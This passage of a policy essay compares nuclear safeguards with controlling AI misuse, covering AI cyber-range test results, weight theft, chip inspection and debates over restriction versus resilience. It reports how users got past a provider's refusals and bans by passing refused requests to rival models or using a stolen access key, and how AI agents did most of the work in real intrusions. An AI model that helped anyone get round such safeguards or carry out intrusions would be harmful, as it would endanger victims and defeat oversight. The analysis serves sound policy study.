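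The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. Every earlier model had failed to complete that attack.

Long sequences of steps help explain how gradual progress can produce an abrupt change in results. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32.

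| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Three successes in ten correspond to a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step, and six in ten to about 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the chance of taking over the network. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them. Each version made only ten attempts, so luck could also explain much of the difference between them.

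Laboratory work also consists of long sequences of steps, but a failed step can waste days and materials. A model that fails at a step on a computer can often try something else within seconds. This is one reason to expect better models to make a difference sooner in hacking than in biology.

The simulated network was an easy target in some respects. The attack began after somebody had already gained access, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and poorly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

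GPT-6 Astra, released in September, may be closer to that. The security company Irregular found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its misuse could threaten real systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. How much work remains for an attacker therefore depends partly on the defender, who can add to it by repairing flaws and watching the network.

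Criminals and spies have already used weaker models against real organisations. Anthropic describes individuals running campaigns between December 2025 and August 2026 that, in its view, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one, an attacker who had broken into a software company extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Across these campaigns, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

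The company can see what its customers asked Claude to do, but not what they would have managed without it, so its account is much less precise than a controlled trial. The cases still show that the remaining work was small enough for these attackers to finish. The cases involved espionage, data theft and extortion, which can do great damage to the victims but are not comparable to a nuclear explosion. An attack on a power grid or a hospital could do worse harm, but would usually require more knowledge of the target.

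### Why a model may matter more to nuclear theft than to bomb-making

Nuclear security specialists seem to worry more about theft and sabotage than about a model teaching a terrorist group to design a nuclear bomb. In 2025 the developers' industry body and a research centre in Vienna held a series of meetings between AI and nuclear experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) reports that the nuclear experts repeatedly named two outcomes as the gravest: the theft of enough suitable nuclear material for a bomb, and sabotage of a nuclear site that causes severe harm to people and the environment.

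Both require access to a guarded place. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives a fuller account of the discussions. Lackner and Kara think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might be able to make a crude bomb using public information. It lacks the material. A model that explained bomb design perfectly would therefore supply information the group could largely get elsewhere, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did in the 1960s.

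A model might do more to help a thief plan. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its plants, partly so that the public can hold it to account. Few people could use so much technical material, so its volume gave some protection, but models can read and combine it quickly. The experts generally agreed that this would mainly help an attacker choose a site and plan, and would speed up familiar kinds of attack rather than create new ones.

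They did not all agree on how much difference the newest models make, since older software can also search large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara note that somebody would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous sites. Leonid Smirnov, who took uranium home from his institute near Moscow, already had access and needed no help to find a target.

A model may help an actor more with stealing nuclear material than with producing it. An enrichment plant still needs engineers, equipment and years of work, whereas better planning might help a thief find a weak point. This conclusion is strongest for small groups. The meetings deliberately excluded weapons development, because assessing it requires classified information, so they provide no evidence about how much a model might help a state. Kemp found that ordinary improvements in engineering tools had gradually made centrifuges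 easier to build, and language models may be another such improvement.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites and materials may be a better focus than testing what models can do. Its members are AI companies, which benefit from advice that gives much of the work to others, and it paid for the meetings on which Lackner and Kara's paper draws. But the reasoning is sound, and it agrees with what historians of proliferation say about fissile material. Better security at nuclear sites helps protect against thieves whichever model they use. Lackner, a former IAEA official, and Kara also want AI companies to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about sites, though they expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear side.

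### Renting a model and having a copy

Someone who wants harmful help from a model may only need to open an account, which costs far less than building, stealing or distilling a model. But the provider can still refuse requests, monitor use and ban the account, whereas someone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and work in private.

One of Anthropic's cases shows the limits of the provider's control. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a service that does not keep records of what customers write. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

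Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through other firms. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Research to make a virus more dangerous may also help with vaccines, and a provider that sees only some of the requests has to guess at their purpose.

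Stolen accounts cause similar problems. In the cyber operations, one attacker used a victim company's Claude access key for about three weeks, so the requests came from a legitimate customer's account.

A ban therefore hinders a determined user but doesn't stop them, and a refusal achieves little if another company's model will answer the same question. But the provider can still connect requests that look harmless separately, and improve its filters after every failure. In another biology case, filters confined a researcher's work to the company's weakest models. The provider can do none of this when the user has a copy of the model. Anthropic banned one defence researcher in China who had also been running another model on an internal network, where the ban had no effect.

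Someone who wants to cause harm may be better off using a hosted model than running their own copy. A hosted model may be more capable and needs no special equipment, so a criminal might risk a ban to get better help. How much capability they would lose by running a copy privately depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. For cyber tasks, AISI measured that lag at six to ten months in 2025 and found in July 2026 that it had narrowed.

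The institute also cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers have so far limited who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities. If an open model catches up, anyone with enough chips will be able to attempt the same 32-step attack.

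## Whether inspectors could notice secret building or theft

Anyone who builds or steals a dangerous capability risks getting caught, which is a reason not to try. Inspectors from the IAEA raise that risk by keeping track of uranium and plutonium. These materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the routine. A state declares how much material it has and where, leaving out mines, mills and some waste sites. Plant operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what is in stock, and the state reports these to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the plants to check the accounts.

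Much of the checking is simple. Inspectors count containers, tip them to test their weight, hold radiation detectors to them and send samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with the floor plan that the state submitted. Before leaving, they may set up cameras and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the cameras recorded nobody touching the material, inspectors don't need to measure the material again.

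The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figure for natural uranium is ten tonnes, because somebody would still have to enrich it.

Inspectors also have to detect the loss before anyone could finish a weapon, so they visit every month, every three months or once a year, depending on how much work the material still needs. They also make some extra random visits. Critics say the quantities are too high and the timetable is too slow for modern enrichment plants.

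### How measurement error can hide a loss

Inspectors can calculate how much material is missing from four figures:

**missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should have 110 left. Inspectors measure 102, so 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, seem to be missing.

A gap of 8 kilograms may or may not mean a theft. Scales are imperfect, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, so even an honest plant's accounts never balance exactly. Suppose the error in the final figure has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1 per cent of the year's receipts, or 2 kilograms. If inspectors accept a false alarm at an honest plant one year in twenty, they should investigate any gap larger than 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 kilograms, so they would investigate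 this one.

A larger plant with equally good instruments has larger errors. The table shows the chance that inspectors would notice a true loss of 8 kilograms, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Plutonium received in a year | Typical error | Gap that triggers an investigation | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
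| 800 kg | 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |

In the largest plant, inspectors would usually mistake the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, 8 kilograms, for ordinary measurement error. If they balanced the accounts every quarter instead of once a year, each balance would cover 200 kilograms, with an error of 2 kilograms. They would then have a 99 per cent chance of noticing if all 8 kilograms disappeared at once. If 2 kilograms disappeared each quarter, the chance would be 26 per cent each time and about 70 per cent over the year, assuming independent errors. But they would also wrongly suspect an honest plant nearly one year in five.

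Inspectors cannot measure every stored container precisely. If 4 containers out of 100 are empty, checking 44 at random gives a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if a little material is missing from every container, a quick check may miss it. Inspectors therefore check many containers roughly and a random few very carefully. For the most sensitive material, Baker reports, the IAEA accepts a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, because going higher would take many more measurements.

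Even so, small thefts can go unnoticed. Leonid Smirnov carried 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of his institute, far less than a significant quantity. The institute was also in Russia, which the treaty does not oblige to accept these inspections because it is a recognised nuclear power.

### Sites that nobody declared

According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the treaty's safeguards. States that wanted a bomb worked elsewhere. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities, which the standard inspections missed. Iraq did some of its work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and other governments learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker writes that Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons. That seems overstated, given how primitive its designs were,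 but the inspectors had certainly missed a large programme.

The governments that negotiated the original safeguards seem to have accepted this gap. Experts suggest these governments expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few countries could build everything a bomb requires, and did not want inspectors going wherever they liked.

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted. It requires them to declare related activities such as making centrifuges. With some exceptions, it also lets inspectors visit almost any place in the country at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, such samples revealed man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites.

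Inspectors still have to know where to look, and they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. They can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether there was any secret nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

A nuclear test is much easier to notice than the training of a language model, which produces nothing like the sound waves, ground tremors and airborne particles from an explosion. A network of about 300 sensor stations detects these signs, and it picked up all six of North Korea's known tests.

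### Counting chips and counting files

The same accounting would work fairly well for AI chips, which inspectors can count without weighing anything. It fails for a model's weights.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | A file of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can declare | Kilograms at each plant | Chips at each data centre | Authorised copies |
| What inspectors can check | Weight and composition | Number and serial numbers | Whether each authorised copy is where it should be |
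| What they find after a theft | Less plutonium | Fewer chips | Every authorised copy still in place |

Inspectors could account for computing time as well as hardware. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the operator's records account for 15 million, the other 6.6 million are unexplained, enough to run about 3,000 chips for the whole period. Those chips may have been idle, or somebody may have used them for a secret training run. Unlike unused plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, unused computing time leaves nothing to measure, so inspectors would need a reliable record of what each chip had been doing.

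If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file private, an inspector's accounts would show an opening stock of one file, no arrivals or official departures, and a closing stock of one file. The balance would be zero whether nobody had copied the model or a hundred people had. Better instruments would not help detect a theft, since copying the file leaves nothing missing.

A theft may leave other evidence, such as an unusual flow of data out of the building or a login from an unexpected place. But somebody has to watch for these signs or keep a trustworthy record of them, and a capable intruder may alter the record or, as in the SolarWinds campaign, go unnoticed for more than a year. Plutonium theft is easier to detect later, because the shortage will still be there at the next inspection even if no guard noticed the theft.

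Inspectors could do little to help detect the other two routes, distillation and open release. A company may recognise distillation from patterns in its customers' accounts, but distillation doesn't change the company's files. Inspectors don't need to detect an open release because the developer announces it.

### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker argues that with enough preparation, governments could verify an agreement on AI training about as well as they have verified nuclear ones. His proposal covers training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, but not data and algorithms, which are harder to track.

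Manufacturers would build a verification device into advanced chips, such as one that logs the chip's activity and reveals tampering. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the declared chips were there and the devices intact, then use the logs to check whether the operator had followed the rules. One rule might require developers to stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches a set level. Yonadav Shavit, whose technical work Baker relies on, has described one way to build such a system.

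Baker expects three main obstacles: secrecy, cost, and a lack of legal powers and precedents. He calls an obstacle manageable if some nuclear inspection system faced one at least as difficult, governments adopted the system anyway, and it worked.

The nuclear precedents are most encouraging on the problem of secrecy. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker hopes engineers can do something similar for chips, so an inspector can confirm that a company obeyed a rule without seeing its model or data.

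By his rough calculations, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than the nuclear inspections that states have accepted. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. Manufacturing the devices would add to the cost of inspections, as would any slowdown they caused.

Nuclear inspectors' legal powers were also limited at first. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at the time would have regarded a surprise visit as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Baker therefore suggests starting with a limited system for AI that governments can easily expand.

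The argument is useful because it replaces a vague worry about software with a list of problems to solve, but it is heavily conditional. When Baker wrote, researchers were still trying to develop affordable chips that could prove compliance without revealing secrets. His test also considers obstacles one at a time, and a system that had to overcome all of them together might fail even if each has a nuclear precedent.

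Among the precedents, Baker found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failures, but also that hardly anyone was known to have tried to cheat. Inspections may deter cheating, or the countries willing to accept strict inspections may have had little wish to cheat. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, whose leaders called for an agency like the IAEA the same year, though he is open about the limits of his case.

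### Small clusters, finished models and missing chips

Inspectors would have to cover more sites, including smaller ones, every year. Suppose governments want to inspect anyone who could train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and training one now takes 10,000 chips running for 90 days. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then two years from now a 90-day run will need 1,250 of the same chips, and four years from now about 156.

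*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) argues that a compute version of the IAEA's "significant quantity" would always be changing. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium may be wrong, as critics say, but it does not shrink every year as a compute threshold would.

Baker recognises that a threshold would need regular updating. Lowering it would keep the same capability under inspection, but inspectors would eventually have to visit universities, ordinary companies and perhaps homes, much like the uranium inspectors in Helen Toner's imaginary history. Leaving it unchanged would keep inspections practical but limit them to the largest developers of the day. Baker's proposal therefore suits a frontier target better than a fixed-capability one.

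Rules about training don't apply to someone who only runs a finished model. K3 runs on 8 or 16 chips, so a group running a stolen copy of a similar model would stay far below any threshold meant for frontier training.

A state that ran thousands of stolen copies in a large data centre would be easier to catch. If the chips recorded which model they were running, inspectors could in theory compare the record with a fingerprint of the model that the rightful owner had supplied. This would be one of the few cases in which chip inspections exposed a theft, but the state would have to let the inspectors in.

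Some chips would also go uncounted, including smuggled ones and perhaps those sold before the rules took effect, which might lack the verification device. Baker says ordinary commercial chips must not be good enough for anyone to evade the system with them, but Chinese firms already use gaming cards for AI.

The concentrated supply chain would help inspectors, who could count advanced chips as they left a few factories and track them from there. Even a very good system would miss some. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of that, the missing 171,000 would hardly matter in a contest between great powers, since they would be only a tenth of what OpenAI has. But in groups of 16, they could run a model like K3 in roughly 10,000 places, which could be enough for every small group that wanted its own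 model.

### What an IAEA for AI could do

An international agency with Baker's chips and the right to visit data centres might well notice a government or company secretly training a frontier model. Such a project needs buildings, electricity and tens of thousands of chips, and intelligence agencies would probably be looking for it too. The international agency would rarely notice a theft of weights and would have almost no chance of finding a small group running a stolen or downloaded copy. "An IAEA for AI" is therefore a reasonable response to secret building but a poor one to theft, which is the larger part of the misuse problem.

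Several scholars in the literature Hatz reviewed prefer a mix of institutions that borrows functions from the IAEA, the climate panel, civil aviation and elsewhere. Others suggest that where governments can't verify an agreement, they could at least adopt shared norms and tell each other more about what they are doing.

The real IAEA also has trouble acting on what it finds. Baker notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties. The agency can withdraw its assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material, and suspend a member's privileges, but these measures are unlikely to stop a government that badly wants a bomb. It can also report the case to the UN Security Council, where other states decide what to do.

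IAEA inspectors found on their first visits to North Korea that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. In Syria, Israel bombed a suspected reactor several years before the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been one. By then Syria was in a civil war, and little came of the finding.

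An AI agency would have even less time than nuclear inspectors, who hope to give governments at least some weeks' warning. A state that diverts nuclear material must still make a weapon from it, but someone with a stolen model can run it as soon as the chips are ready. A cyberattack may need little further preparation, so a monthly inspection could easily come too late.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, in their AI Frontiers commentary, want governments to give up the idea of an IAEA for AI, worrying that it would take up time and energy they could use better. They would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as America's food and drug regulator and the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. Institutions already regulate most areas in which people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and Kahn and Horowitz think improving those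 institutions would achieve more than creating a new agency.

This is sensible for most uses of AI, because a bank or hospital wants its customers' trust and so has a reason to follow a recognised standard. A thief doesn't, and a standards body would be no better at noticing one than an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Kahn and Horowitz were not trying to solve that problem. They wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction.

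Standards might still reduce theft if they covered how companies guard their models. An auditor cannot tell whether someone copied the weights last month, but can check how many employees can copy them, how fast data can leave the company's network, and whether anyone reviews security alerts. These checks would be more useful than counting files, because the original files remain after someone copies them.

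### Why international control failed in 1946

Countries also have to agree to any inspection system. Governments came closest in 1946 to giving an international body real control of a dangerous technology, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why they failed.

In March 1946 a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the State Department that became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspections would not be enough, so they proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous step itself. Countries would run power stations on material that the advisers wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

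President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. Under the Baruch Plan, countries would lose their Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

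The Soviet Union replied within days with the Gromyko Plan, which reversed the American order by putting disarmament first. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had such weapons, so it was never going to accept. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

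Baruch's vanity and the long argument over the veto hurt the plan's chances, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs and expected to stay ahead for years. Some were so confident that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet explosion, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

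The order of the plan's steps was itself a problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, both unknown to the Americans. The plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Inspection was also dangerous for the country inspected. Any search thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet atomic plants were, and several prominent Americans were calling for an attack on the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have reassured the Americans without threatening the Soviet Union. They rely mostly on American history, because historians have written less about the Soviet side, but Soviet objections at the time fit this explanation.

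The plan was still influential. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls it the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy and counts modern nuclear safeguards as part of its legacy.

### The same problem for AI

According to Hatz, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The researchers expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

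Kamel emphasises that the treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. He thinks limits on computing power would need a similar promise to share the benefits of AI.

Boudreaux's condition is hard to meet for frontier models, because the United States is ahead and China would suspect that any freeze was meant to keep it behind. Misuse may be a more promising subject for an agreement, because neither government gains if a terrorist group gets a model that can help it make a biological weapon. But inspections would help least with misuse, and an agreement would have to deal with Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

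If Baker's chips worked, the choice between openness and security would be less stark than it was in 1946, because an inspector could confirm that a training run complied with the rules without learning how the model worked. Governments would still have to reveal where their data centres are, which is risky when strategists such as Dan Hendrycks propose deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

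Another commentary from AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of relying on futuristic technology. Auditors who can question staff and read internal records might well discover a secret project. They would also see the company's best ideas, which they could easily remember and pass on.

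## Restricting access or preparing for spread

Inspectors are unlikely to find a small group running a copied model, so governments can try to keep such groups from getting one, or they can make society harder to harm. Most people who write about misuse by criminals and terrorists want some of each. They disagree about how long restriction can work and how much freedom to give up for the time it gains.

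### Keeping models from terrorists

The most detailed plan for restriction is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They would rely on threats of sabotage to restrain rival powers, but they think terrorists are too unpredictable to deter and that governments must therefore limit what terrorists can do.

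Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even bitter rivals share this interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped contain the danger from Russia's poorly guarded enriched uranium and chemical weapons. They hope the United States and China will each guard their AI chips for similar reasons. Their plan covers chips, weights and the models that companies offer to the public.

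They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres and use cameras that reveal tampering to check that the chips were still there. They would also confirm the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

Updates to a chip's built-in software could help enforce the rules. A chip would prove its location by exchanging signals with several computers in known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply comes back within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip could then shut down if it was in the wrong country or had not received a fresh electronic permit.

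Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who believe in open technology, but consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Chinese nationals, they say, make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send that talent abroad. They think a model stolen by a rival government is less dangerous than one anyone can download, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

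Models on public sale would have several layers of safeguards. Developers would train them to refuse harmful requests and would filter both requests and replies. "Circuit breakers" would interrupt a model when its internal activity indicated that it was working on a weapons-related topic. Identity checks would let a verified virologist ask questions that an anonymous customer could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed liable for part of the damage if somebody used its model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing developers, because good practice changes too quickly for a regulator to write down.

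The argument about chips is the weakest part of the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their benchmark scores, and infer that export controls would substantially limit rogue actors. The correlation is a good reason to expect a developer with few chips to build a worse model, but it has little bearing on a group that downloads a model somebody else built. Chips that shut themselves down would work better because they could affect even a small cluster, but a smuggler has no reason to install the necessary update. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that shutdown features would only reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

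### Toner's adaptation buffers

Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to this plan. She is open to each of its parts but rejects the aim of keeping a capability from terrorists indefinitely, because the controls would become more intrusive and less effective as the capability got cheaper.

She proposes thinking of the gap between the newest models and the widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Its length is

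**buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can see the capability coming**

so there are two ways to lengthen it. Companies can delay wide availability by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also give earlier warning, for example by running trials of how much models help beginners with biology. She judged that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens. The Boston trial found much less benefit than forecasters expected, so she may have been early, but an early warning at least gives defenders more time.

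In that time, governments could help power and water companies prepare for attacks, build the best models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, improve disease monitoring, and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples of the scale of effort required.

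She has also noticed that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, hold a position close to her own. They hope to delay open releases by a year or two, and often worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as an exception because they explicitly want to prevent misuse indefinitely.

Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if they do. Even one threat could cause huge damage if the buffer was short or the defences were hard to put in place.

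Suppose a hospital system needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable software and the buffer lasts five months. The hospitals are then exposed for 13 months. A restriction that extends the buffer by three months cuts the exposure to ten months, which is worth having but leaves most of the problem unsolved. Replacing the software three months faster would help just as much, and faster replacement would still be useful when the next model came out.

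### The objection to extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, worry about what governments would do with the power to restrict AI. They set out their case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

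- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. A treaty against publishing the weights of a model with a virologist's expertise would meet the first two criteria, but would not necessarily meet the last if legislatures approved it.

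They mainly fear that restrictions would keep expanding. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to control open releases, and perhaps ordinary customers' access to closed models too. It would face similar demands with each new technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

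Kapoor and Narayanan say the nuclear regime was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without, and that governments did not need to rebuild it every few years. This slightly overstates the regime's stability, since exporters tightened their rules after India's 1974 test and the IAEA strengthened its inspections after the Gulf War. Still, two overhauls in several decades is slow by the standards of AI.

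Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report them, but nobody restricted access to computers. They add that automated tools have long been able to find far more software flaws than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

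Non-proliferation also seems brittle to them. If society relies on it and someone then finds a much cheaper way to train models, the protection fails all at once, with nobody prepared. This is a good reason not to depend on restriction alone, but it doesn't count against a restriction that gives people time to prepare.

Resilience is hard to fund and carry out because it needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies, and work by schools, hospitals and small businesses that have little to spare. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and think this weakness explains the appeal of restrictions that a president can impose alone. Their preferred policy therefore depends on government improving, which may not happen. Restrictions, however, erode even if governments enforce them well.

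### When a temporary restriction may still be needed

In June 2026 the Trump administration improvised restrictions on language models. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the White House issued an order early that month setting up voluntary reviews of new models. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The ban seems to meet all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria.

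Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticise this way of governing but think some form of government review will probably be necessary. A few weeks' head start might have been enough for the companies that control important software, because they can repair it quickly. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take much longer. Officials also cannot recall a dangerous open model.

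They suggest starting with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main centre for testing AI models, and preparing tests for open models in advance that assume users will remove the safeguards. Without such preparation, frightened officials may ban open models in a crisis, so someone who dislikes extraordinary powers has a reason to support an orderly review.

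Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time, and they agree that restricting access might help in the short run. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do when an open model is about to reach a dangerous level. Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid the release, at least for virology, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prepare society for it.

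The case for a ban is stronger in virology than in hacking. Defenders can use a hacking model to repair the flaws it finds, but a model that helps design a pathogen doesn't produce and distribute a vaccine. The ban would still have to cover every country with a capable developer, because one published model file would defeat it.

### Defending a power grid

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to prepare for a capability's spread. It traces harm through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it to do harm, the attempt succeeds, and its success causes further damage. Restriction affects development and spread, while adaptation assumes the capability will spread and reduces the harm that follows.

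One of their examples is a small group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies their suggestions to a power grid.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Examples for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The number of attempts | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Models that find and repair flaws; networks through which operators warn each other |
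| Remedy | The damage from a successful attack | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed plans for restarting the grid; compensation |

These reductions multiply. A rough estimate of the yearly damage is

**expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $100 million. The expected annual damage is $100 million. A capable open model then quadruples the attempts and doubles the chance of success, which raises the damage to $800 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the chance of success, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the damage falls back to $100 million, even though everyone still has the model. Any one of these measures alone would reduce it only to $400 million.

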